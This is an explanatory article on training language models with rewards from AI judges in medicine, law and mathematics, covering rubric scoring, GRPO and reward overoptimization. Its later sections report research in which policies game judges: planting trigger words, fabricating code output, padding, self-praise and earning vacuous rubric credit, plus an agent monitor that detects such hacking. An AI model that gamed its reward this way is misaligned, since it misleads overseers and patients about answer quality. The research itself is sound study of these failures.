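# Training on rewards from AI judges that medical, legal and mathematical experts would overrule

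## How an AI judge turns specialist work into a training reward

Reinforcement learning trains a language model, called the policy, by having it attempt a task many times, scoring the attempts, and adjusting the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. In medicine, law and proof-writing, a second AI model, called the training judge, can read and score each attempt.

Suppose a parent types "My baby has a fever" and the policy writes a reply. The judge receives the question, the reply and a rubric, which is a list of criteria for a good reply. This question comes from HealthBench, a medical benchmark from OpenAI, and two criteria written by physicians apply to it. The first is that the reply should recommend care with enough urgency, without being alarmist or burying the referral in text. The second is that it should either ask for the missing facts that determine whether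 this is an emergency or give advice for each likely situation. Each criterion is worth 5 points, so a reply that meets one of them scores 5 out of 10, and in training a fraction like that becomes the reward. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) used the fever question to test finished models, one of which failed both criteria, but training on rubrics works the same way.

An AI judge is unnecessary where a program can check the answer, for example by comparing a numerical result with the known one or running code against tests. A program can't check a reply to the parent this way, because many different replies would be good and the right one depends on facts the parent has not given. Similarly, two competent lawyers can reach opposite conclusions from the same facts and both deserve a high mark for their arguments. A proof exercise usually states the conclusion in advance, so the grade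 has to depend on the steps rather than the last line. Software such as Lean can verify a proof written in a formal language, but not one written in ordinary mathematical prose.

Specialists could in principle mark the answers themselves, but there are too many. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy on 12,519 medical prompts, with 16 answers to each prompt and five passes through the data, or about a million answers in roughly a day and a half. Their rubrics averaged about 26 criteria in a sample of 500 prompts, which implies about 26 million verdicts, or 72,000 hours of specialist time at ten seconds each. HealthBench has only 5,000 conversations, yet 262 physicians contributed to building it over 11 months. Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026), in *Health-SCORE*, cite that figure as a reason to economise on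 expert labour. The verdicts are also needed during training, because each update depends on them.

### One training step

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the medical version of the loop that later work builds on. One of its questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65 kg man with severe metabolic acidosis (dangerously acidic blood) in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150 mEq because correcting the acidity too fast can do harm.

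The step begins with the policy writing several answers to the question, 16 in this set-up and 8 in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. Random sampling makes the answers differ. They are on-policy samples, which means they come from the model as it is at that point in training. The next step will use a slightly different model.

The judge then checks each answer against the rubric and returns yes or no for every criterion. The prompt in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* allows only true-or-false values, while Mahmoud and colleagues have the judge explain each verdict and tell it to fail a criterion if any required part is missing.

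A weighted sum turns the verdicts into one number:

R = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Here wᵢ is the weight of criterion i, and sᵢ is 1 if the judge finds the criterion met and 0 if not. Dividing by the total weight keeps rewards comparable between prompts with long and short rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues give an "essential" criterion a weight of 1.0, an "important" one 0.7, an "optional" one 0.3, and a "pitfall", which an answer earns by avoiding a mistake, 0.9. The bicarbonate rubric has two essential criteria, three important ones, one optional and one pitfall. Take an answer that applies the formula and uses the patient's data correctly, then recommends all 780 mEq with no warning:

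- Weight available: 2 × 1.0 + 3 × 0.7 + 0.3 + 0.9 = 5.3
- Weight earned: 1.0 (formula) + 0.7 (patient data) = 1.7
- Reward: 1.7 / 5.3 = 0.32

Published versions calculate the reward differently. *RubricArmor* (2026) weights every criterion equally, so the reward is the fraction of criteria met. HealthBench gives negative weights to criteria that describe bad behaviour, and subtracts points when the judge finds it. In an example from *OPD Before RL* (2026) about neck pain from leaning over a phone, clear instructions on posture and symptom relief add 9 points, advice to text less and call more adds 6, and failing to say which worsening symptoms need professional help subtracts 5. On those three criteria alone, a reply that gives only the posture and symptom-relief instructions scores 9 − 5 = 4 out of a possible 15, or 0.27. A bad enough reply would score below zero, but some training set-ups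 set negative rewards to zero.

The last calculation compares the answers with each other. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a training method from the 2024 DeepSeekMath paper, gives each answer an advantage:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose the group has only four answers, including the one above. Two others recommend the safe dose, explain it, use the patient's data and warn about overcorrection, but skip the formula, the worked calculation and the optional item. The fourth meets every criterion.

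- Rewards: 0.32, 0.62, 0.62, 1.00
- Mean 0.64, standard deviation 0.24
- Advantages: −1.3, −0.1, −0.1, +1.5

The update then changes the policy's parameters to make the words in answers with a positive advantage more probable and the words in answers with a negative advantage less probable. The two middling answers become slightly less probable despite their fair scores, because those scores are slightly below the group average. Many set-ups add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, though *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* trains without one by default.

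The policy learns nothing about the task from a group in which every answer gets the same reward, because all the advantages are zero. One practical benefit of long rubrics is that they make such ties less common. When *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* merged each medical rubric into a single pass-or-fail item, about two thirds of the groups were tied.

### Forms of judge reward

Scoring item by item is the most common form, and it records which criteria earned the points. The judge can instead give one overall rating, usually from 1 to 10, which the trainer rescales to between 0 and 1. The trainer may show the judge only the question and the answer, or add a reference answer or the whole rubric. Gunjal and colleagues compared these options by training on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and testing on 1,000 others. The policy scored 23.9% when the judge rated answers without a reference or rubric,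 and 31.7% when it had a reference answer. When the judge gave an overall rating using a rubric, the policy scored 34.8% if physicians had written the rubric and 35.9% if a model had derived it from reference answers. The score fell to 32.0% when the model wrote the rubric without a reference answer. Expert input therefore improved the results, whether it came through the rubric or the reference answer.

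For proofs, developers can also train a grader. They collect proofs that people have marked, train a model to predict the marks, and use its predictions as the reward. An older, related method is the process reward model, which scores a solution step by step. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) lists a version that multiplies the step scores together, so one bad step lowers the score for the whole solution. A trained grader can work without a separate rubric for each problem, but because it learned from marked examples, it may miss a kind of mistake that was rare in them.

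The main medical dataset in *Rubrics as Rewards* has about 20,000 questions, with an average of 7.5 grading criteria each. GPT-4o wrote these rubrics from reference answers, and a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, judged the policy's answers, so two models separated experts from the reward. Training with rubrics improved HealthBench scores by up to 31% relative to training on ratings alone. But GPT-4o-mini also graded that test, so some of the gain could come from the policy adapting to that particular judge. A smaller gain of up to 7% on a multiple-choice science test is harder to explain that way.

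The approach spread quickly. Shan and Shao's main table, from August 2026, lists 19 methods that train on explicit written criteria or something similar, and eight of them use GRPO. In medicine, *InfiMed-ORBIT* (2025) applied rubric rewards to open-ended medical dialogue, and *ClinAlign* (2026) found that rubrics verified by doctors made better rewards than the original drafts. Yang and colleagues replaced the separate rubric for each conversation with 29 reusable criteria, and a model picks the relevant ones.

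### Where judge and expert part ways

The judge–expert gap is the difference between the judge's verdicts and those of qualified specialists on the same outputs. It includes over-credit, where the judge accepts what experts would reject, and under-credit, where it rejects what they would accept. Weak judges can over-credit much more often than they under-credit. Mahmoud and colleagues considered one small open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, as a judge. Measured against a panel of stronger AI models on medical answers, it wrongly passed a criterion in 37.1% of its verdicts and wrongly failed one in 1.0%.

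Over-credit has two sources. In a judge error, the judge misapplies a sound criterion. In a rubric gap, the judge applies every criterion correctly, but the rubric omits or misweighs something experts care about. A better judge helps with judge errors but does little for rubric gaps.

The bicarbonate question can produce both judge errors and rubric gaps. One criterion requires the step-by-step calculation and then the lower, safer dose. If the judge marks it as met for the answer that stops at 780 mEq, because the arithmetic is complete, that judge error raises the reward from 0.32 to 0.45. Even the correct reward of 0.32 looks too high, since the answer recommends about five times the safe starting dose and a physician might well give it zero. The rubric gives the safe dose the same weight as knowing the formula, which is a rubric gap. Another gap is that no criterion penalizes a dangerous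 dose of a second drug, so an answer could include one and still score 1.0.

Suppose a legal memo addresses whether an employee can still sue over a dismissal, and one criterion requires it to state the filing deadline and apply it to the client's dates. If the memo states the deadline but never counts the days, the judge makes an error by passing it on that criterion. But the memo might count the days and still rely throughout on a decision that a higher court has since overruled. If the rubric has no criterion for whether the authorities are still good law, a judge can apply it perfectly and award full marks.

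The well-known false proof that all horses are the same colour relies on an inductive step that works for larger groups but fails in going from one horse to two. A judge that passes this proof on the criterion "the inductive step holds for every n" has made an error. A rubric gap arises when the criteria list steps from a model solution, such as a useful lemma or a reduction to a simpler case, but none requires the reasoning between those steps to be valid. A proof can then meet every criterion even if it assumes the result halfway through.

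Mahmoud and colleagues devised a way to measure the two sources, the judge and the rubric, separately. They give the training judge and stronger judges the same answers and the same rubric, so any disagreement comes from the judging. Then they have the stronger judges compare answers with and without the rubric. If the judges' preference reverses, that suggests the rubric is the source.

### Evidence about what experts would say

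Claims that an expert would overrule the judge rest on evidence of quite different strength.

The best evidence comes from specialists who regrade the outputs themselves. In *CLR-voyance* (2026), a project on decisions about hospital inpatients, clinicians first compared answers without knowing which model had written them, then revised the rubrics, and then graded the trained model's answers with the revised versions. Specialists who only mark existing criteria as met or unmet can expose judge errors but not gaps in the rubric. To find those gaps, they need to be free to compare whole answers or change the rubric. The source of the answers also matters, because a judge that grades ordinary answers accurately may fail on answers that training has shaped to score highly.

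In the next arrangement, experts write the criteria and a model applies them. In the fever case, physicians wrote the two items, and a model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, decided whether the replies met them. The items come from HealthBench's consensus criteria, which *RubricsTree* (2026) describes as covering only behaviours on which the physician panel strongly agreed. Experts therefore decide what counts, but the model can still misjudge a particular answer. HealthBench's creators compared their own grader, GPT-4.1, with physicians, which supports results from that grader more than results from a substitute such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

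The weakest kind of evidence is the verdict of a reference judge, a stronger AI model or panel of models that stands in for experts and takes no part in training. Mahmoud and colleagues use GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and describe the panel as a stronger reference rather than ground truth. They checked it against about 3,200 pass-or-fail labels from medical experts and found that it agreed with them within the range that human graders agree with each other. However, each label covered a single criterion, and the answers came from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, not from the models being trained. Reference judges can grade every checkpoint of a run, which no group of physicians could do, so most measurements of how the gap changes during training depend on them. But they may share blind spots with the training judge, and if both pass the same bad answer, the measured gap is too small.

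## Why training enlarges small disagreements between judge and expert

A judge can agree with experts about nearly everything a policy writes today and still provide a bad reward, because training changes what the policy writes. An agreement rate is an average over current outputs, so a rare kind of answer barely affects it. But if the judge scores that kind of answer too high, training can make it common.

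### A worked example

Suppose a policy writes two kinds of medical answer, plain and padded. The judge and the expert both score plain answers 0.60. Padded answers bury the same advice in extra warnings and loosely related facts, and the judge scores them 0.75 while the expert scores them 0.45. Padded answers make up only 5% of outputs at the start of training, so the judge looks accurate. An auditor who drew 20 outputs at random would have a 36% chance of seeing no padded answers.

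Now train the policy on the judge's scores, with the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model: a constant β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy's output probabilities have moved. Training then tries to maximize

average reward − β × KL(new policy ‖ starting policy)

At the maximum, moving a little probability from one answer to another gains nothing. That condition fixes the new probabilities:

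new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

The padded answers receive 0.15 more reward than the plain ones, so training multiplies the odds of a padded answer over a plain one by exp(0.15/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. This factor is about 20 when β = 0.05 and about 403 when β is halved to 0.025.

| | Padded share | Judge's average | Expert's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 0.61 | 0.59 |
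| β = 0.05 | 51% | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| β = 0.025 | 96% | 0.74 | 0.46 |

The average judge–expert gap is proportional to the share of padded answers, so it grows about nineteenfold, even though the scores for each kind of answer never change. The formula does not include the expert's scores. Training on those scores instead, with β = 0.05, would have cut padded answers to about 0.3% of outputs. A low starting share gives only limited protection. Padded answers that began at 1% of outputs would still reach 80% with β = 0.025.

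Real runs usually stop before they reach this optimum, but GRPO favours small, consistent biases. In a group with one padded answer and 15 plain ones, the padded answer gets an advantage of +3.9 and each plain one gets −0.26. The advantages would be the same if the judge scored padded answers at 0.61 instead of 0.75, because dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the size of the difference. Answers in a real group also differ in other ways, which weakens the effect.

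### The rise-then-fall curve

In this example the expert's average falls from the start, because only padding varies. Real training usually improves some things as well, so true quality can rise before it falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this rise and fall in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* and describe it as a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

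They studied reward models, which are trained graders that predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Measuring the curve with people would have taken too many labels, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the humans. Its "gold" scores counted as the truth. The researchers used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller "proxy" reward models on most of those labels, and then trained a policy against each proxy. The proxy's score kept climbing, while the gold score rose and then fell. This formula fitted the gold score well:

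R(d) = d × (a − b log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, a sets the early gains, and b sets how fast they erode. By this formula, quality peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance. Larger proxies had a smaller b, so quality peaked later and higher. A larger policy started out better but peaked at almost the same distance. Changing the KL penalty did not change the gold score at a given distance, so in this set-up the penalty worked like stopping training early.

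Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in quality mainly to answers that move outside the range the proxy learned from. For instance, if longer answers were usually better in its training data, the proxy may go on rewarding length after it has stopped helping. If the proxy's score were instead the true score plus independent, well-behaved noise, training would partly select answers that scored well by chance. True quality would then rise less than the proxy predicted, but it would still rise.

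The size of the effect could differ with human experts, because an AI model supplied the ground truth here, but curves of the same shape appear elsewhere. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's preferences as a stand-in for true quality.

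A judge can also become less accurate as the policy improves. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty reward checks, cites a judge working without reference answers that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one. That test took place outside reinforcement learning. Almost all published error rates likewise come from fixed sets of outputs, so they may understate error rates during training.

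### When the judge only accepts or rejects

Some judges return a single verdict, such as whether a proof is valid. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) worked out when training on such verdicts makes a policy worse. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where an automatic check scores each answer.) They divide answers into correct answers, accepted errors and rejected answers. Let p be the share of answers that the judge accepts, and q the share of accepted answers that are errors. The reward is p, and the share of correct answers is p(1 − q).

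A rising q does not by itself mean that correctness falls. Suppose acceptance rises from 60% to 70% while q rises from 10% to 20%. Correct answers go from 54% to 56% of the total. If q rises to 25% instead, they fall to 52.5%. Proposition 3.1 of the paper gives the general condition. Reward rises and correctness falls between some two moments of training if and only if, at some moment,

p × (rate of change of q) > (1 − q) × (rate of change of p)

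The left side is the correctness lost as accepted answers shift toward errors, and the right side is the correctness gained from higher acceptance. This follows from the product rule applied to p(1 − q) and the paper's idealized assumption that training always moves the policy in the direction that raises acceptance fastest. Correctness can therefore fall only while the reward is rising.

Proposition 3.2 explains what makes q grow. Let c be the direction in which the policy's parameters would have to move to raise the log-probability of correct answers fastest, and let e and r be the same for accepted errors and rejected answers. The share of errors among accepted answers grows if and only if

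(e − c) · (c − r) + q‖e − c‖² > 0

The paper calls the first term correctness-to-hack leakage. It is positive when the changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour errors over correct answers. Suppose the judge rejects sketchy medical answers and accepts thorough ones. The policy learns to be thorough, and if padded answers look more thorough than good ones, training favours the padded answers most. The term is negative when the same changes favour correct answers over errors.

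The other term, hack bias, is never negative. Errors that the judge accepts earn the full reward, so each update shifts the policy toward them in proportion to their share. As their share grows, the shift gets stronger, which can increase the share again. This loop does not have to continue, because c, e and r all change as the policy changes.

Both terms come from the reward gradient, p(1 − p)[(1 − q)c + qe − r], which is the direction in which training moves the policy. The log-odds of an error against a correct answer change at a rate of (e − c) times this gradient. Substituting the formula for the gradient into this rate gives the condition above, multiplied by p(1 − p).

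Moya and colleagues tested the result in a small simulated task where they could calculate every probability. Leakage started at −1 and ‖e − c‖² at 4, so errors' share of accepted answers should grow at first only if it starts above a quarter. When the share started at 10%, reward and correctness both rose. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout. With errors starting at 30%, changing only the features of the rejected answers could make correctness fall early or rise throughout.

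They also trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace digits according to a rule. The checker looked only at the last two of 12 output digits, and each prompt contained a hint with those two right and at least one error before them. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. The experiment shows how large the gap between acceptance and correctness can get, but the shortcut was easy to find because earlier fine-tuning had already taught the model to copy the hint.

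The propositions assume a fixed judge, a fixed set of prompts and gradient flow, meaning exact gradients followed in infinitely small steps. Real training uses sampled answers and finite steps. The propositions also assume no under-credit, meaning the judge accepts every correct answer. They cover only accept-or-reject rewards, so they do not apply directly to rubrics that give partial credit. The paper also proves that it is generally impossible to tell from training logs alone which accepted answers are wrong.

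### Random noise and errors the policy can learn

An accepted error in this analysis is an answer that the judge accepts every time. A judge that errs at random usually does less harm. Suppose it accepts 20% of bad answers and rejects 10% of good ones, whatever they contain. Good answers then earn 0.9 on average and bad ones 0.2. The difference is

J = 1 − over-credit rate − under-credit rate = 0.7

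*Rate or Fate?* (2026) uses this index, J, to measure how far a checker is from guessing. When J is positive, good answers earn more on average and no kind of bad answer is favoured over another, so learning mostly continues in the right direction, but more slowly. When J is zero, the model learns nothing from the reward, and when J is negative, bad answers earn more on average.

Experimental results are broadly consistent with this. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, and a Qwen model still reached 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. But a Llama model collapsed when the researchers reversed 30%, and slower learning can lower final accuracy if training has a fixed budget or a KL penalty.

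A systematic error depends on something in the question or answer, such as a phrase or a format, so the policy can learn to trigger it. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted errors in an otherwise perfect checker for decimal arithmetic. In one run, the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly". The policy learned to open with that word and mostly kept reasoning correctly, but its accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker. In another run, the word was "python". The policy learned to write code and then make up its output, and accuracy fell to 0.6%.

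Egashira and colleagues trace the outcome mainly to how often the triggering behaviour occurs at the start and whether it tends to accompany correct answers. Common behaviour led to collapse if it tended to accompany wrong answers and to a plateau if it tended to accompany correct ones. Rarer behaviour that accompanied correct answers could also lead to a plateau, because training on correct answers made it more frequent. Rare behaviour that accompanied wrong answers tended to die out, so training does not exploit every flaw in a judge.

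They also showed that a lower initial error rate can lead to a worse result. One checker accepted near misses both above and below the true number. Another accepted them on one side only, so it made strictly fewer mistakes on the same answers, yet the policy trained on it ended up less accurate, probably because one-sided errors push the policy to consistently overestimate or underestimate. A medical judge might similarly accept unnecessary referrals but never missed ones, and its overall accuracy would not show that all its mistakes favor referral.

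### Good answers that training removes

Under-credit instead penalizes correct work. If a judge sees four valid proofs of the same theorem and rejects the one that takes an unusual route, the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0. Each of the usual proofs gets an advantage of +0.58 and the unusual one gets −1.73, so the update makes the unusual proof less likely.

Suitably brief answers can nearly disappear the same way if the rubric awards points for detail that the patient does not need. Suppose 10% of answers are brief and the rest are plain answers scoring 0.60. An expert would give the brief ones 0.70, but the judge gives them 0.50. With β = 0.05, training cuts them to 1.5% of outputs.

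This loss is easy to miss because the judge wrongly rejects fewer answers as the policy stops writing the kind it under-credits. In an extreme test by Egashira and colleagues, the checker rejected every correct answer written in English. Its under-credit rate began near 100% but dropped quickly, although the checker never changed, because a Qwen model switched to Chinese and an OLMo model began repeating certain English words that confused the language detector. Both models learned the arithmetic after a delay. An audit of on-policy samples late in training could therefore find little under-credit even if training on the judge's rewards had already eliminated a whole style of good answer.

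Wrong verdicts can also lower the policy's accuracy. Gupta and Joshi report a mathematics study in which a rule-based checker rejected correct answers over details such as notation. The policy scored 51.8, compared with 54.5 when the researchers corrected those verdicts. If a judge rejects every answer in some area, the policy learns nothing there. The effect may be greatest on hard problems. One judge in the survey rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest.

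### Biases planted in an AI judge

The experiments by Moya and Egashira and their colleagues used simple programs as checkers. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known biases in the kind of AI judge that scores medical answers. An ordinary judge first scored each answer against its rubric. A second judge then looked for one particular feature, and the reward was

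reward = rubric score + 0.5 × (1 if the feature is present, otherwise 0)

The researchers could therefore see the clean rubric score separately from the bonus, which is impossible with a judge's natural biases. They tested four features:

- Tone: friendly or reassuring closing phrases.
- Wording: particular words or phrases, such as "feel free" at the end of a medical answer.
- Format: a fixed layout, such as exactly three sections.
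- Self-praise: statements that the answer is good or meets the request.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, an instruction-following dataset, in eight runs with one bias each. They dated the onset of reward hacking to the step where the bonus for the favored feature had clearly raised the average reward and that feature had become frequent among top-scoring answers. Six of the eight runs reached that point.

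| Planted bias | HealthBench: onset step | HealthBench: final score | VerInstruct: onset step | IFBench: final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.4 | – | 33.3 |
| Tone | 68 | 43.2 | no hacking | – |
| Wording | 91 | 44.4 | 116 | 27.3 |
| Format | no hacking | – | 301 | 27.3 |
| Self-praise | 460 | 36.1 | 478 | 23.7 |

Before training, the model scored 42.8 on HealthBench and 31.7 on IFBench, a separate test of instruction following. In the HealthBench runs with a tone or wording bias, the model still improved slightly, so comparing it only with the starting model would have made the training look successful. The harm is visible only in comparison with the run without a planted bias. Self-praise took much longer to appear but left the model well below where it started.

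Most of the biases that the policy exploited early involved features that already tended to occur in good answers. During the first 60 steps, friendly closings were about as common in good medical answers as in bad ones, while self-praise was noticeably more common in bad ones. This fits the finding by Egashira and colleagues that a trigger spreads more easily when it accompanies correct work, though we have only six runs. With the wording bias on HealthBench, the phrase went from 20% to 60% of outputs in 18 steps, so checking every 50 steps could have missed the whole change.

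Because a bonus of 0.5 is large on a scale from 0 to 1, Wang and colleagues repeated the HealthBench wording run with other sizes. Hacking began at step 70 with a bonus of 1.0, compared with step 91 in the original run. With a bonus of 0.3, hacking still occurred but began later, at step 133.

To test detection, the researchers gave an AI agent the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores from the six runs where hacking occurred, but not the clean scores. The agent compared early and late answers, guessed what had changed, counted how often the pattern appeared and narrowed down when it began to spread. It flagged all six runs. Its best version was off by 20 steps on average in dating the onset and cost about five cents a run. Simpler monitors that examined each checkpoint separately missed three of the six runs, since something like a closing phrase looks suspicious only when it spreads.

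The test did not measure false alarms, because every run contained hacking. The planted features were visible on the surface, and a judge that accepts wrong drug doses might leave no such pattern. The clean score also came from an AI judge. Two of the paper's authors, rather than clinicians, checked it on a sample from 24 training steps, and their scores differed from the judge's by 0.095 on average.

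## Medical answers that the judge credits by mistake

A judge can over-credit medical answers even without a planted bias. Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI used ordinary judges and measured how much of the credit a policy gains during training comes from the judge's mistakes. They also tested whether a better judge solves the problem.

### One training recipe, two judges

They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, in four runs, two on medical questions and two on science questions. The two runs in each subject differed only in the judge used for training. One used GPT-4o-mini, a cheap model from 2024, and the other used GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger open model that costs much more to run. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a large collection generated by AI models.

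Before training, the researchers had several candidate judges grade the policy's answers to 1,000 prompts in each subject. They compared the verdicts with the majority vote of three reference judges (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) and chose one judge from each end of the range. The over-credit and under-credit rates below are shares of all verdicts.

| Training judge | Subject | Agreement | Over-credit | Under-credit |
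|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Medicine | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Science | 75.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | Medicine | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | Science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 2.4% |

Every 25 training steps, the current policy answered the same 300 test questions. The training judge and the three reference judges graded those answers against the same rubrics.

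### The exploitation rate

A rising reward can mix real improvement with false credit. To separate them, the researchers looked only at what the policy had just started getting credit for. They call the false share of this new credit the exploitation rate, and calculate it as follows:

1. Find the criteria that the training judge marks as met now but marked as unmet at the last checkpoint.
2. Add up the weights of these newly credited criteria.
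3. Add up the weights of those that all three reference judges reject.
4. Divide the rejected weight by the total newly credited weight.

Suppose the parent from the HealthBench example asks about a baby's fever, and the rubric has these five invented criteria:

| Criterion | Weight | Training judge, last checkpoint | Training judge, now | Reference judges accepting it now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
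| Says that a fever in a baby under three months needs urgent care | 10 | Unmet | Met | 3 of 3 |
| Asks for the baby's age and temperature | 8 | Unmet | Met | 0 of 3 |
| Explains how to take a baby's temperature | 6 | Unmet | Met | 1 of 3 |
| Recommends regular feeds | 4 | Met | Met | 0 of 3 |
| Warns against aspirin | 2 | Unmet | Unmet | 0 of 3 |

The newly credited criteria have weights of 10, 8 and 6, which add up to 24. The criterion about age and temperature, which has a weight of 8, is the only one that all three reference judges reject, so the exploitation rate is 8/24, or 33%. The real calculation pools the criteria for all 300 questions.

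The rule counts a credit as wrong only if all three reference judges reject it. Two of them reject the criterion about taking a temperature, so that credit is not counted. If a majority were enough, the rate would be 14/24, or 58%. The rule also excludes the credit for regular feeds, which is false but not new. The exploitation rate therefore measures false credit among the latest gains, not the share of the whole reward that is false.

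### False credit grew under the weak judge

With the weak judge, the exploitation rate in medicine rose from 39% to 65% over training, meaning that by the end about two thirds of the newly credited weight was for criteria that none of the reference judges considered met. In science, the rate rose from 63% to 75%. With the strong judge, the rate stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend in either.

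In the medical run, the weak judge's reward kept rising after the answers had stopped improving. The reference judges' score, which counts a criterion as met only if all three accept it, rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then slipped to 0.36 by step 450.

This stall makes the exploitation rate harder to interpret. Once a policy has learned the criteria it can really satisfy, it has fewer correct credits left to gain, so the false share of new credit can rise even if the amount of false credit does not. But this can't fully explain the rise, because progress also levelled off late in the strong-judge medical run and the exploitation rate there did not climb.

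Exploitation also increased when the researchers repeated the weak-judge medical run with the 14-billion- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. Both models scored higher with the reference judges than the 7-billion-parameter model, but their exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

HealthBench provided a check that used neither the training judges nor the reference panel. GPT-4.1 scored the policies' answers to 1,000 prompts against HealthBench's physician-written criteria. The scores below are percentages.

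| Training step | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.4 | 21.4 |
| 200 | 29.3 | 30.3 |
| 350 | 28.5 | 31.9 |
| 450 | 27.7 | 31.6 |

With the weak judge, the score peaked at step 200 and then fell. The paper reports that the loss was a quarter of the earlier gain, but the loss calculated from its step-by-step scores is about a fifth. With the strong judge, the score kept rising until step 350 and then held nearly steady.

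Both policies still scored well above the untrained model on this test. By this measure, the weak judge's mistakes reduced the improvement but did not make the policy worse than it was before training. However, frontier models that compared whole answers without a rubric preferred the untrained model.

### Why 92% agreement leaves room for so many false credits

A judge can agree with the reference panel on 92% of verdicts even when up to a fifth of its new credits in medicine are wrong, because the two figures have different denominators. Agreement covers every verdict, including those where the judge correctly marks a criterion as unmet, while the exploitation rate covers only criteria that the judge has just accepted.

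A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Before training, the policy's medical answers earned about 29% of the available rubric weight from the reference judges. Ignoring differences in weight, that is about 292 criteria met out of every 1,000. The strong judge misses 32 of these and wrongly accepts 48 others:

- Criteria it accepts: 292 − 32 + 48 = 308
- Share of these that are wrong: 48 / 308 = 16%

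So about one in six of the strong judge's credits was already wrong before training, and the 15–21% seen during training is not much higher. New credits may also be harder to judge, since an answer that has only just started to pass a criterion is often borderline.

The same calculation for the weak judge gives 103 wrong credits out of 327, or 31%. That is fairly close to the 39% at the start of training but far below the 65% at the end. The initial error rate therefore accounts for roughly all of the strong judge's later false credit but only about half of the weak judge's. These estimates are approximate because the initial error rates use the panel's majority vote, while the exploitation rate requires all three judges to reject an answer.

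A developer choosing a judge should therefore check what share of its credits are wrong, as well as its overall agreement. The less often a policy meets the criteria, the larger that share can be for the same overall agreement.

### Three kinds of mistake

The four runs produced 53,447 false credits. For each one, GPT-5.4 read the criterion and the judges' explanations and wrote a sentence on why the training judge had given credit by mistake. A smaller model then sorted the sentences into three types. The clinical examples here are invented because the published descriptions leave out the medical content.

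| Type of mistake | Share | Criterion | What the answer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a compound criterion counts as the whole | 36.0% | Asks for the baby's age and temperature | Asks only for the temperature |
| Implied content counts as stated | 34.6% | Asks how old the baby is | Says that the danger depends on age, but never asks |
| A loose match in topic counts as the specific point | 29.4% | Says that a fever in a baby under three months needs urgent care | Says to see a doctor if a fever lasts |

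Without the information that the baby is six weeks old, a reply may give advice suited to a toddler. A parent told to wait and see whether the fever lasts may delay getting care by hours.

Most of the compound mistakes happen when a criterion requires two things and the judge credits an answer that meets only one. These cases make up 32.9% of all false credits. The grading prompt forbids this, so instructions alone do not prevent the error.

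The weak judge made about seven times as many false credits as the strong one, but the mix of error types was almost the same for both. The mix also changed little between medicine and science or during training. Mahmoud and colleagues take this as a sign of fundamental limits in checking answers against rubrics, but the criteria could also explain it. Both judges used the same rubrics, and about half of the medical rubric weight is for specific claims, such as that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass in pregnancy, which dilutes the blood. A claim like that has several parts, so any judge can miss one. The sorting may also have made the two judges look more alike than they are, since the same models described and classified all the mistakes.

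On either reading, a stronger judge makes fewer mistakes of the same kinds. Splitting compound criteria into single requirements might therefore help both weak and strong judges, though these runs did not test it. The stable mix of mistakes also suggests that the policy got more credit from mistakes the judge was already making, without having to discover an unusual trick.

### Credit that survives when the content is gone

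*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) studies a similar mistake called vacuous credit, in which the judge passes a criterion even though the answer completely leaves out the required information or action. In the paper's example, a patient asks how often to have check-ups after receiving a stent, a small tube that holds an artery open, and whether the schedule varies by region. The rubric requires the answer to ask where the patient lives. The model replies that guidelines differ between regions but doesn't ask for the location or give a schedule, and the judge still passes the criterion.

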